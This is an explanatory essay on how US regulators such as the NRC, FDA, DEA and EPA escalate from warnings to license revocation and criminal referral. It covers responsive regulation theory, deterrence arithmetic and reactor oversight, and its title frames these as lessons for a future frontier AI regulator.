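# How regulators escalate from warnings to license revocation and criminal referral, and what a frontier AI regulator would need to do the same

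## What licenses and graded sanctions are

A license is a government permission without which an activity is unlawful. Nobody may start up a nuclear reactor, for example, until a regulator has agreed to it. Most activities, such as opening a bookshop, need no such permission, and the state steps in after somebody breaks a rule. A regulator that grants a license can attach conditions, send inspectors to check that they are met, and revoke the license. It can also use milder measures, from a letter of complaint to a fine, or go further than revocation and refer the case to criminal prosecutors. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite call this graded set of measures an enforcement pyramid, in which regulators use the mild measures at the base often and the severe ones at the top rarely. Under their theory of responsive regulation, the regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only when a firm does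 not comply.

Whether a regulator of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) could work the same way depends partly on AI and partly on the existing systems of licenses and graded sanctions, which vary considerably between agencies. Four US agencies have long experience with them: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

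### What a license changes

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how US federal agencies make decisions, a "license" is any form of agency permission, including permits, certificates, approvals and registrations. The NRC licenses civilian reactors and the possession and use of radioactive materials, such as the isotopes hospitals use to treat cancer. The FDA approves each new medicine before a company may sell it, and the approval covers the factories that make it. The DEA registers those who handle controlled drugs, from manufacturers and wholesalers to pharmacies and prescribing doctors. The EPA oversees permits for discharges into water and emissions into air, but the states issue most of them, under programs the EPA has approved.

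A state that has signed an agreement with the NRC licenses most radioactive materials within its borders, while the NRC still licenses the reactors. Indiana became the 41st such state in September 2026, according to an NRC release carried by Newsroom America, and took over about 213 licenses in hospitals, universities and industry.

Licensing rules can prohibit work well before the dangerous activity begins. According to the NRC's Enforcement Policy, nobody may begin building a reactor without a construction permit or one of a few equivalent authorizations. If a company starts building a uranium enrichment plant before the NRC has finished its environmental review, the agency has grounds to refuse the license.

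Once a license is required, a firm can break the rule by operating without one or by going beyond what its license allows. In March 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a $9,000 penalty against a mining company, Phoenix Federal No. 2 Mining, under its rule on activities that require a license. In January 2025 it proposed the same penalty against Paramount Builders, which had a license but used radioactive material for purposes the license did not authorize. Neither violation depended on anyone being harmed, which is much of why licensing appeals to a regulator whose worst accidents are rare and very large.

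Under a license, a serious violation can also raise the question of whether the firm should be doing the work at all, which a fine does not settle. The NRC presumes that a licensee that meets its requirements is protecting the public adequately, and a serious breach undoes that presumption. If the failure puts in doubt the licensee's ability to run the activity safely, the agency may demand immediate action, up to a shutdown, according to the draft policy that its chairman, Wright, approved in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*.

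### The rungs

Some violations are too slight for even the lowest formal sanction. NRC inspectors normally leave "minor" violations out of their reports, though the licensee must still correct them. They record slightly more serious ones as "noncited" violations but issue no notice, provided that the licensee is fixing the problem and, as a rule, did not act willfully.

A notice of violation is a formal letter that states which requirement the recipient broke and usually requires a written plan of correction. In its notices, the NRC asks for the reasons for the violation, the steps already taken and their results, the steps still to come, and the date of full compliance. The FDA's counterpart is a published warning letter telling a firm that it is in significant violation and may face further action.

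A consent order is a binding order whose terms the agency and the firm have negotiated; the NRC calls its version a confirmatory order. A consent decree is a negotiated settlement that a court enters and can enforce as its own order.

A civil penalty is a fine imposed without a criminal conviction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not intend its penalties to put a licensee out of business or leave it unable to afford safe operation. When it wants an activity to stop, it issues an order instead. Suspension withdraws all or part of a license temporarily, and revocation withdraws it permanently. Each has its own legal tests. The firm can normally demand a hearing before the order takes effect, but if the order is immediately effective, any hearing comes afterwards. A bar order prohibits a named person from working in the regulated industry, whatever happens to the employer.

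A criminal referral sends a case to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges. Federal agencies refer cases to the Department of Justice. Referral is the most severe step in the pyramid, but an agency can take it without trying lesser sanctions first. The decision to refer depends heavily on whether the violation was willful. NRC policy defines willfulness to include both deliberate misconduct and careless disregard of requirements, though criminal statutes set their own tests.

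The four agencies do not hold the same instruments.

| Rung | NRC | FDA | DEA | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice of violation | Warning letter | Letter of admonition | Notice of violation |
| Negotiated settlement | Confirmatory order | Consent decree, through a court | Memorandum of agreement | Consent order, or consent decree through a court |
| Civil penalty | By the agency's own order | Only for certain listed violations | Through a court case brought by Justice Department lawyers | By the agency up to a statutory cap; larger sums through a court |
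| Suspension | Order suspending the license, at once if need be | Suspension of a product's approval for an imminent hazard | Suspension of the registration, at once for an imminent danger | No general equivalent for discharge and emission permits; emergency orders or injunctions instead |
| Revocation | Order revoking the license | Withdrawal of the product's approval | Revocation of the registration | Termination of the permit, usually by the state that issued it |
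| Bar on a person | Order prohibiting work in NRC-licensed activities | Debarment from working for drug applicants | None of its own | No bar from the industry; exclusion from federal contracts |
| Criminal referral | To the Justice Department | To the Justice Department | To federal prosecutors; the DEA is itself part of the Justice Department | To the Justice Department |

Of the four regulators, only the NRC can escalate from a letter to revocation entirely on its own authority. The FDA has no general power to fine a drug maker for poor manufacturing, so it needs Justice Department lawyers to go to court for most steps between a warning letter and the loss of a product's approval. The DEA also needs those lawyers to seek penalties, but it can revoke a registration without them. The EPA can impose large fines but often does not control the permit it might want to end.

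A regulator without intermediate sanctions may be less likely to use its severe ones. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, warns in its *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* that officials who have only very severe sanctions, such as closing the establishment, will very rarely use them, because doing so would cause considerable economic and social harm and might provoke considerable political backlash. It recommends a range of responses, from a simple warning through published notices and fines to prosecution and closure, with a follow-up inspection whenever the agency has chosen a mild one. However, an agency with too many mild options may never use the severe ones.

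### The shape of the pyramid at the NRC

The NRC publishes enough figures for readers to draw its enforcement pyramid. It sorts most violations into four severity levels, from Level IV (of more than minor concern) up to Level I (led or could have led to serious safety or security consequences). At operating reactors, it instead grades most inspection findings by color, from green through white and yellow to red. According to the NRC's *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions*, violations at Level III or above and findings at white or above count as "escalated", as do civil penalties, notices to individuals and orders against a license.

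The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 73 escalated actions. Of these, 54 were notices without a penalty, 14 were notices with proposed penalties totaling $188,000, and 5 were orders. None of the orders suspended or revoked a license.

The penalties were small. All 14 went to users of nuclear materials, such as hospitals and engineering firms, and none involved a reactor. Of the eleven penalty cases the NRC describes, seven were for $9,000 each, including one against Yale-New Haven Hospital. The largest, $45,000, was against International Isotopes, an Idaho company that broke licensing rules when it imported and transferred special nuclear material (plutonium or enriched uranium).

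Three of the five orders were confirmatory. One imposed a $17,500 penalty that the NRC had proposed against a Puerto Rican firm, Almonte Geo Service Group. The last barred a manager at Titan Inspection from NRC-licensed work for three years because he had deliberately told a radiographer to work without the second qualified person that the rules require. Three months before, Titan had received a notice without a penalty for breaking a different provision.

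The next year was similar. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* that the NRC took 71 escalated actions in 2025. Of these, 56 were notices without a penalty and 12 carried proposed penalties totaling $203,400, again none of them against a reactor. One of the other three must be the confirmatory order on the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, which is listed in the NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions*. The other six entries on that list are notices, including one to the operator of Watts Bar in Tennessee for broken loudspeakers in the public address system and one to Arkansas Nuclear One, where a licensed operator had browsed the internet while on watch in the control room.

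Lesser violations are far more common than these few dozen cases. In 2024, NRC inspectors recorded about 5 to 11 of them per operating reactor, depending on the region, or over 400 across a fleet of more than 90 reactors. Users of nuclear materials accounted for another 154. Reactors had more than twenty lesser violations for each escalated action, while materials users had only about three.

Good compliance would explain why the NRC imposes so few severe sanctions. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 operating reactors in the NRC's highest performance category for 2025, and 2024 was the twelfth year in a row without a red finding. The NRC also welcomes the large share of notices without penalties, because it says this shows that most licensees find and correct their own violations. But that share is weak evidence, because a licensee normally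 pays nothing for its first non-willful Level III violation in about two years if it corrects the problem, no matter who found it. The performance categories and colors are also the NRC's own grades, so they could be good even if the agency had grown lenient.

A regulator's reluctance to punish would explain the same numbers. In June 2024 the NRC settled with Curium, a maker of medical isotopes, over ten apparent violations in an incident that spread contamination across a whole site. Curium agreed to wide-ranging corrections, and the NRC agreed not to issue a citation or penalty. Eighteen months later the NRC proposed a $72,000 penalty against Curium after two employees at its plant in Noblesville, Indiana, received radiation doses above the legal limit. The first settlement may have been too lenient, but the NRC defends such settlements on the grounds that mediation typically gets broader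 corrections than ordinary enforcement does, and two incidents are not enough to show whether it was. Mild outcomes can also have causes other than reluctance. The NRC settled with Mistras Group over the willful falsification of calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants, but it lists Mistras as a nonlicensee, so it had no license to revoke.

The counts also depend on how much inspection takes place. Lesser violations among materials users rose from 91 in 2020 to 190 in 2022, and the NRC suggests the 2020 figure may be low because the pandemic kept its inspectors away from many sites. The counts depend, too, on which regulator is responsible. Two of the eleven penalty cases in 2024 involved organizations in Indiana, where the state has since taken over the licensing of radioactive materials.

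## Why start with persuasion and escalate

An agency that sends dozens of notices and suspends no licenses may be timid, or it may be doing what an influential theory of enforcement recommends. The theory comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1995), first published in 1992, which draws on Braithwaite's years of fieldwork with inspectors and on Ayres's work in game theory. Ayres and Braithwaite thought scholars and officials had wasted a long time arguing over whether companies obey only under threat or respond to persuasion. They asked instead when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade.

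### Motives that an inspector cannot see

Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* bases the argument for starting with persuasion on firms' reasons for obeying the law. Some companies comply only when it pays, while most comply most of the time simply because it is the law. The same executive may think mainly of profit on one occasion and of duty on another, and an inspector cannot reliably tell which motive she will encounter.

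Regulators can misjudge how a company will respond to persuasion. Braithwaite (1993), in *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, describes a case from Australia's Trade Practices Commission, which enforced competition and consumer law. The commission caught Solomons Carpets, the country's largest carpet retailer, in what it regarded as misleading advertising. It had more serious cases to litigate, so it offered a settlement in which Solomons would pay its customers more than a court was likely to fine it. All the commissioners expected Solomons to refuse. But Solomons' chairman, the retired patriarch of a family company, was dismayed at the prospect of a criminal allegation. He accepted the terms and sought his chief executive's resignation, and Solomons paid for a campaign to teach its competitors the advertising rules. Braithwaite, who was a part-time commissioner around that time, concedes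 that most firms would simply have minimized their costs, but he argues that a regulator loses little by asking first.

Starting with threats can do more harm than starting with persuasion. A safety manager who cares about her workers resents an inspector who treats her as a cheat, and she may keep following the letter of the rules but stop trying to do better than they require. Punishment is also expensive, and Braithwaite remarks that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. When regulators rely on punishment, firms learn to exploit loopholes, the state responds with ever more specific rules, and inspectors end up concentrating on simple, visible violations. Where technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules, there may be no up-to-date rule to enforce, so regulators have to rely mostly on persuasion.

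Firms that care about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. His percentages are an administrator's impressions and too rough to rely on, but the pattern explains why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to be able to punish firms even in an industry where most are decent.

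In Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid, the regulator starts with persuasion and sends a warning letter if that fails. If the firm still doesn't comply, the regulator moves to a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution, then suspending the license, and finally revoking it. When the firm complies, the regulator forgives it and returns to persuasion. Braithwaite ranks losing the license above prosecution because he wants the last step to work even on people who aren't deterred by threats, such as an Appalachian mine owner who chases the inspector off his property with a gun. A larger fine might not change his behavior, but closing the mine removes the danger whatever he thinks.

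Severe sanctions are meant to influence firms even if the regulator rarely uses them. A firm that knows resistance can lead to those sanctions has a reason to comply when it gets a warning letter. A firm that was already willing to comply can feel trusted because nobody has threatened it. Braithwaite therefore expects a taller pyramid, with more severe sanctions at the top, to let the regulator do more of its work through persuasion at the base.

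### A game between the regulator and the firm

The political scientist John Scholz arrived at nearly the same advice without assuming any goodwill. In his model, the firm wants only to minimize its costs, the agency wants only results, and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, gives the example of a firm with a new, cheaper way to control emissions. The EPA could let the firm use it if it cuts emissions more than the legally required technology would. Both sides would gain, but the firm might exaggerate the reductions, and the agency might also demand the required equipment after the firm has paid for the alternative.

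Scholz illustrated this dilemma in 1984 with numbers for a plant that emits sulfur. Each cell shows the sulfur removed in a year and what the firm pays.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Regardless of what the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency gets 25 more tons removed by enforcing every rule. If they meet only once, they should therefore end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players end up worse off when each makes its own best move.

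Repeated meetings can change the outcome. Suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying whatever the firm did in the previous round. A firm that evades for one year saves $1 million, but the next year the agency enforces every rule and the firm, cooperating again, pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading once is worthwhile only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. The threshold is the same for a firm that evades permanently, because it saves $1 million once and pays $1 million extra in every later year.

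Scholz's greedy firm and Braithwaite's mixed-up executives thus call for the same treatment, which Braithwaite takes as a sign that the advice is robust. This agreement justifies some confidence, because a regulator need not know which account is true of the firm in front of it. However, both accounts assume that the agency notices cheating and reliably responds to it, and real agencies often do neither.

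### The arithmetic of escalation

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, a firm complies if

c ≤ p × F

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, and F is the fine. Scholz lists what the model takes for granted: fully informed firms that maximize their own benefit, unambiguous laws, legal punishment as the main reason to comply, and agencies that make the best possible use of their resources. He still finds it useful where those conditions hold, but he thinks they cover only a small part of regulation.

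Even if its assumptions hold, the deterrence model can require fines too large to impose. Braithwaite imagines a kind of stock market manipulation that earns $10 million on average and that the authorities can detect and prove in one case in a hundred. A fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. Collecting such a fine might bankrupt the firm and put its workers out of a job, so the state will not impose it. The law professor John Coffee called this the deterrence trap.

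Escalation offers a partial way out, because a firm that expects further inspections has more to lose than the fine. If L stands for everything that being caught today adds to the firm's later costs, through closer inspection or through harsher sanctions next time, the condition becomes

c ≤ p × (F + L)

with later costs discounted at whatever rate the firm uses.

Suppose a firm would save $1 million a year by skipping a safety test. Inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching it each year, and the fine is $2 million. The expected fine is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000 a year, so a firm that cares only about money skips the test and pays the fine when caught. At that detection rate, the fine would have to be more than $5 million to deter it, and the law may not allow one that large.

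Now suppose the regulator announces that it will suspend the license of any firm caught a second time, which would cost this firm $30 million. After its first fine, skipping the test for another year would save the firm $1 million but carry an expected loss of 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million. The firm starts testing. The regulator never suspends anyone, and its annual report lists one modest fine.

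The threat fails if the firm knows the regulator will never carry it out, perhaps because the public depends on what the firm makes. A second violation then brings only another $2 million fine, the expected cost falls back to $400,000, and the firm skips the test again. But the threat can work even if the firm is unsure it will be suspended. If the firm puts the chance of suspension at q and otherwise expects another fine, the expected cost is 0.2 × (30q + 2(1 − q)) million dollars. That reaches $1 million when q is about 0.11, so a chance of roughly one in nine is enough.

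A believable threat of suspension can still fail to deter a first violation, because a firm can skip the test until its first fine, which takes five years on average, and comply from then on. To deter the first violation, being caught must bring costs that the firm cannot escape by behaving well afterwards. In the example, these must come to at least $3 million on top of the fine, if the firm does not discount them, since 0.2 × ($2 million + $3 million) is $1 million. Compulsory outside audits might cost that much. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend more frequent inspection of firms that resist, to cancel out what they gain by delay.

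Regulators have many reasons not to escalate, and firms can often guess them. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, mention a lack of resources, fear of the political consequences and weak support from judges. An agency may also be unwilling to take even a small step until it has enough evidence for the largest one. In some cases, English fisheries inspectors would send a written warning only if the evidence was likely to stand up in court. But firms can also overestimate a regulator. Keith Hawkins, in a 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors, found that they presented prosecution as the start of something dreadful, although the fines courts imposed were trivial. Such a bluff can work for years, until a firm with good lawyers tests it.

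### When revocation is the only weapon

The OECD warns that officials who have only very severe sanctions rarely use them, so such a regulator can deter little. Suppose revocation would cost the firm in the example $500 million. A regulator would almost never close a company over one missed safety test, so the firm puts the chance of revocation at one in a thousand if it is caught. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected cost of skipping the test is 0.2 × 0.001 × $500 million, or $100,000, which is too little to deter the firm. A $6 million fine that was certain to follow detection would have deterred it, because the expected cost would have been $1.2 million.

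Braithwaite describes a broadcasting regulator whose only real sanction is to take a television station off the air, so its threat of "cooperate or else" carries little weight. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid" because of the large gap between the warning and the next step. He suggests that it may be even worse than having no formal sanctions. Britain's prisons inspectorate, for example, could not punish anyone, but it could still advise, warn and finally embarrass a prison in the press. The threat of revocation also cannot deter a firm that already expects to lose its license from making the violation worse.

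The same difficulty affects Braithwaite's evidence for having severe sanctions at the top. He and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law, and found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. Australia's Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks. He called these agencies "benign big guns". Braithwaite admits that the data cannot show whether they achieved more than the others. The data also cannot show why they were so mild. One of them was the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, whose great power was to revoke broadcasting licenses, the sort of sanction he considers almost unusable. It may have been mild because everyone feared it, or because it had few other sanctions it could use.

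Greater severity may not help in every setting, either. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* draws on research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. The article concludes that the "benign big gun" idea fails as a general theory of how to regulate social action. Revoking a license differs greatly from armed struggle, so this conclusion does not defeat the case for severe final sanctions in business regulation. That case does, however, have to rest on evidence about businesses.

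### A second pyramid for whole industries

Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for choosing how to regulate an industry. At its base, the government leaves the industry to regulate itself. If that fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, and inspectors can take action against a firm that breaks them. The next level is government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is government rules with mandatory punishment.

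Braithwaite found enforced self-regulation at work in American coal mines. No single roof-support rule suits both deep and shallow mines, or both gassy and non-gassy ones. The Mine Safety and Health Act therefore requires each operator to write its own roof control plan. The law sets standards for seven common methods, and an operator that wants to use another method must persuade the regulator that it is at least as safe.

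A scandal at one firm could bring stricter rules for the whole industry, so firms have a reason to police one another. A trade association, for example, may press a careless member to improve. Licensing can itself be a step in this pyramid. Braithwaite sketches a version that rises from self-regulation to negative licensing, under which anyone may operate until the regulator excludes them, then to ordinary licensing, and finally to a tax on harm.

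Mandatory punishment prevents a regulator from never using its strongest sanction. US law, for example, specifies what the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, must do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. Baldwin and Black count such laws as an obstacle to responsive regulation because they limit the agency's discretion. But limiting discretion also makes the agency's threats more credible. The drawback is that the agency must then punish firms it would have done better to forgive.

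### Objections and replies

Tit-for-tat works only if the regulator and the firm expect to meet again. Baldwin and Black note that in some industries regulators and firms meet too seldom for the regulator to escalate. On Scholz's figures, a firm that puts the chance of another encounter below one half does better to cheat, even if it values next year's money as highly as this year's. Ayres and Braithwaite concede the point for a traveler who cheats foreign customs officers once and never returns. They reply that punishing everyone would cost too much except for the most serious offenses, so for lesser ones the state may still do best by relying on those who are willing to put things right. This is a fair answer about costs, but it gives up on deterring those who aren't willing. The objection matters most in industries like sea fishing, where boats move around and inspectors see only a small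 share of the catches landed, and much less for a regulator that deals with a handful of large firms every month.

An inspector may also mistake an honest error for cheating and punish it. The firm may then stop cooperating, which gives the inspector a real reason to punish. Scholz argues that the middle rungs limit this damage, because a small penalty in a doubtful case lets both sides return to cooperation more quickly than a ruinous one would.

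In a 2005 enforcement study for Defra, the British environment and farming ministry, Baldwin and Black found that the ministry, local authorities and the police shared responsibility for illegally dumped waste. When several bodies are responsible, a firm may not know who is demanding what or which of them it needs to listen to, and a warning from any one of them loses force. Middle rungs cannot fix this confusion. The remedy is to put one agency in charge, which a theory of how a single agency should behave does not cover.

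Starting with persuasion can be wrong when the first violation might be a catastrophe, because revoking the license after a second would be too late. Baldwin and Black say that where the risks are potentially catastrophic, the right reaction may be to go straight to the higher levels of enforcement. Braithwaite does not really dispute this. He writes that a nuclear plant cannot be allowed to run under incompetent or defiant management, and he treats starting with persuasion as a presumption that a regulator can set aside.

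In later work he matched the response to the type of firm. Negotiation still comes first, but after that a virtuous firm gets more negotiation, a calculating one gets deterrence, and an incompetent or irrational one loses its license. This is hard to apply because inspectors cannot easily tell such firms apart, which is the observation the theory began from. A regulator can usually judge the danger of an activity more easily than the character of the people in charge. It therefore seems safer for the regulator to choose where to start on the pyramid based on the hazard, and to choose later steps based on the firm's conduct.

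Some regulators have started with strict enforcement and relaxed it later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and whether they were willing to comply. It says the strict start helped both sides get used to the new rules. Ayres and Braithwaite instead expect regulators to learn more by starting with persuasion. In their experience, staff give tip-offs to an inspector who arrives as a friendly persuader, while one who arrives as a tough enforcer learns little. Both could be right. Friendliness helps when employees already know about a problem and want someone to fix it, but it does little to reveal how a whole industry will respond to an untried rule.

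Moving back down the pyramid may be harder than moving up it, because harsh sanctions damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. Baldwin and Black add that a constant threat of harsher sanctions can make "voluntary" compliance impossible. Ayres and Braithwaite's reply is mostly about how officials should behave. They think the regulator's power should be obvious but that its officials should rarely mention it. They suggest that a taxpayer is likely to apologize and pay if the auditor assumes a misunderstanding of the law, but to fight if the auditor assumes dishonesty.

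They also recommend that the regulator escalate as far as it must within one round of inspections, then begin the next in good faith while remembering what it has learned. Such a fresh start is plausible for a firm that has paid a fine, but less plausible for one that has lost three months' revenue to a suspension, and a psychological argument cannot settle whether it would work. The energy efficiency regulators that Regulatory Frontlines describes did soften after being strict from the start, but a firm may find initial strictness easier to forgive than a punishment for something it did.

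The most awkward objection is that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, regulators were more likely to be cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited many of them from that industry. Those are also the conditions in which inspectors start to see things as the firm does, or to take its money. Agencies have traditionally guarded against this by rotating staff, but a rotated inspector cannot build the long relationship that tit-for-tat depends on.

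Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party instead, which they call tripartism. A public interest group would see everything the regulator sees, join negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. In workplace safety, the third party can be a trade union, whose elected representatives accompany the inspector and can bring a case if the inspector will not.

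Critics have replied that such groups may become shadow regulators, that people will dispute whom they represent, and that gridlock may result. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has neither power nor information. It therefore suits a factory with a strong union better than a technical field in which only the firms understand the product. Braithwaite draws on some of the same thinking in his later work on developing countries, where he argues that campaign groups and other businesses can make up for a state regulator's weaknesses. On the *responsive regulation* page of his website, he calls this scheme a "pyramid of networked escalation".

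Lawyers tend to object that responsive regulation is unfair. As Baldwin and Black report, the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that it makes the sanction depend on whether the firm cooperates, when it should depend on how serious the violation was. A firm that causes widespread harm and apologizes may get off lightly, while one that disputes a minor violation is punished severely. Scott answers that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and practices, as British agencies agreed to do when they signed an Enforcement Concordat in 1998. Publication would make sanctions predictable but not proportionate. A regulator can do better by basing the sanction on both seriousness and cooperation, as the NRC roughly does when it grades a violation by severity and then considers correction in deciding whether to fine.

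## Warnings, closer inspection and negotiated orders

The NRC weighs seriousness and cooperation even for small violations. For example, if a construction firm misses a leak test that its license requires for a soil-density gauge containing a radioactive source, the NRC's response depends on how dangerous the lapse was, who found it, whether it had happened before and whether it was deliberate.

### A small violation at the NRC

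The 2020 edition of the NRC's Enforcement Policy tells staff to consider four things when they rate a violation: the harm it caused, the harm it could have caused, whether it hampered the agency's oversight, and whether it was willful. Violations fall into four severity levels. For example, a violation is Level I if a safety system failed when it was needed in a serious event, Level II if the system could not have done its job for an extended period, and Level III if it could not have done its job for a fairly short time. Level IV covers lapses with little or no potential for harm.

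Poor paperwork can also count as a serious violation, because the NRC relies on licensees' own records and reports. The agency normally cites a firm for failing to report an event it knew about, even if the firm did not realize it had to report it, but not if the firm never knew of the event.

If the NRC rates the missed leak test at Level IV, its response depends on whether the firm has a corrective action program, an internal system for logging problems, finding their causes and tracking the repairs. If the NRC has inspected the program and judged it adequate, it can normally leave the violation uncited, even if its own inspector found it. The firm must enter the lapse in its program and restore compliance within a reasonable time, and the violation must not be willful. The firm does not have to reply in writing. A small gauge user may have no such program, in which case it normally gets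 a notice of violation for anything the inspector finds first, and can avoid one only by catching and correcting its own mistakes.

A firm can also lose this leniency by repeating a violation. If the gauge user misses the test again because it never fixed its calendar, an inspector who finds the lapse will normally write a notice. Under the 2020 policy, a violation counts as repetitive if the firm's correction of an earlier one should have prevented it. That policy exempted reactors from the repetition test for green findings, their least serious grade. The agency revised the policy in February 2026, partly to define words such as "repetitive" and "isolated" more clearly, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025).

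### Why willfulness closes the lenient route

The missed test becomes a more serious matter if the firm's manager signed a form stating that it took place. The NRC typically considers a willful violation for Level III or higher, even if the underlying lapse was small. Inspectors see only a sample of what licensees do, so they depend on honest records for the rest. One forged form casts doubt on all the firm's other records, including those of the corrections that justify leaving small violations uncited.

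As a narrow exception, the NRC can leave a willful violation uncited if the firm found and promptly disclosed it, the person responsible was a junior employee acting without management's involvement, and the firm's response was strong enough to deter its other workers. The director of the Office of Enforcement must approve each exception. If a firm refuses to correct a minor violation within a reasonable time, the NRC stops treating it as minor.

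In August 2024 the NRC sent a Level III notice to Southern Nuclear because a senior technician at its Hatch plant had falsified radiation and contamination surveys, which the plant uses to decide what protection workers need. The NRC treated the falsification as much more serious than an uncited violation, but did not impose a fine.

### Closer inspection of reactors

Most violations at operating reactors go through a separate system, the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since April 2000. Staff place each reactor in one of five columns based on inspection findings, graded from green to red, and performance indicators, which are statistics that operators report every quarter. The table follows the NRC's manual chapter *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, which took effect in May 2026.

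| Column | What puts a reactor there | Who at the NRC meets the operator | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green results only, apart from white findings the operator identified itself | Nobody, beyond routine contact | Correct its own problems |
| 2 | Any other white result | A branch chief or division director | Find the causes and correct them under NRC oversight |
| 3 | One yellow result | The regional administrator | Analyze the causes of its problems together |
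| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | The agency's top staff official or a deputy | Carry out a performance improvement plan |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The agency's top staff official or a deputy | Stay shut down |

Reactors in columns 2 to 4 also receive extra NRC inspections. These raise the chance of detecting the next violation, which is p in the deterrence formula, without any change in the fine. The operator must also pay inspection fees and spend staff time on the inspections.

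The table limits how long officials can delay the next step. The NRC divides reactor safety into seven areas, called cornerstones. If a yellow result leaves one of them degraded for more than five consecutive quarters, the reactor moves to column 4 without any new finding. For a reactor in column 4, staff must consider every quarter whether to declare its performance unacceptable or move it to a special process for troubled plants that have shut down, and must record their decision. A milder or harsher response than the table prescribes needs the approval of the agency's top staff official, who then informs the commissioners.

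Few reactors get far along this scale. According to Nuclear Engineering International, only five were outside column 1 in 2025, all in column 2: Hope Creek in New Jersey, South Texas Project unit 2, V.C. Summer in South Carolina and both units at Watts Bar in Tennessee. Each had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve.

The NRC has loosened the system considerably since those results. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the commissioners decided early in 2026 that white findings would no longer count toward a reactor's column if the operator identified them itself. Inspectors will still follow up on these findings. Rewarding candor in this way is sensible, because operators have less reason to look for problems if finding one brings extra inspection. The commissioners also decided that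 several white findings together would no longer put a reactor in column 3. More reactors may therefore appear in column 1 in future years without being any safer.

In March 2026 the commissioners approved a smaller inspection program. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency mainly argues that reactors perform better than they did in 2000, which makes some reduction reasonable. The cut to inspections of operators' corrective action programs is harder to defend. NRC staff had observed that these inspections produced more findings than any other type, and the agency uses them to check the programs it relies on when it leaves small violations uncited. Teams will now visit every three years instead of every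 two, with two inspectors instead of four. Under the NRC's September 2026 procedure, each visit takes 64 to 81 hours.

### From observation to order at the FDA and the EPA

FDA investigators who see objectionable conditions at a drug plant give its managers a list of observations, known as Form 483, when the inspection ends. The list is not yet a decision that the firm broke the law. If the firm replies within 15 business days, officials generally consider its answer before they decide whether to send a warning letter.

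The warning letter is more serious, partly because the FDA publishes it where the firm's customers and investors can read it. The FDA may also withhold approval of new products the firm wants to make at the plant. If officials are still not satisfied with the corrections, they can ask the Justice Department to seek an injunction. The firm often agrees to a consent decree instead of fighting the case.

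The EPA can issue many of its orders itself. Under the Clean Air Act, if a plant violates its permit or its state's air pollution plan, the agency must notify the plant and the state and wait 30 days. After that it can order the plant to comply, impose a penalty or go to court. A compliance order can give the plant at most a year, and the EPA cannot renew it.

### Negotiated orders as conditional licenses

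A firm that signs a consent order or decree accepts duties that its competitors do not have, and in return it can usually keep operating, in effect under a conditional license. In a typical FDA decree, a drug maker stops producing the affected medicines until an outside expert certifies its corrections and the FDA agrees in writing that production may resume. The decree may set a deadline for each stage of the work and the amount the firm pays for each day it is late. The product approvals stay in force, but the firm can use them only on the decree's terms.

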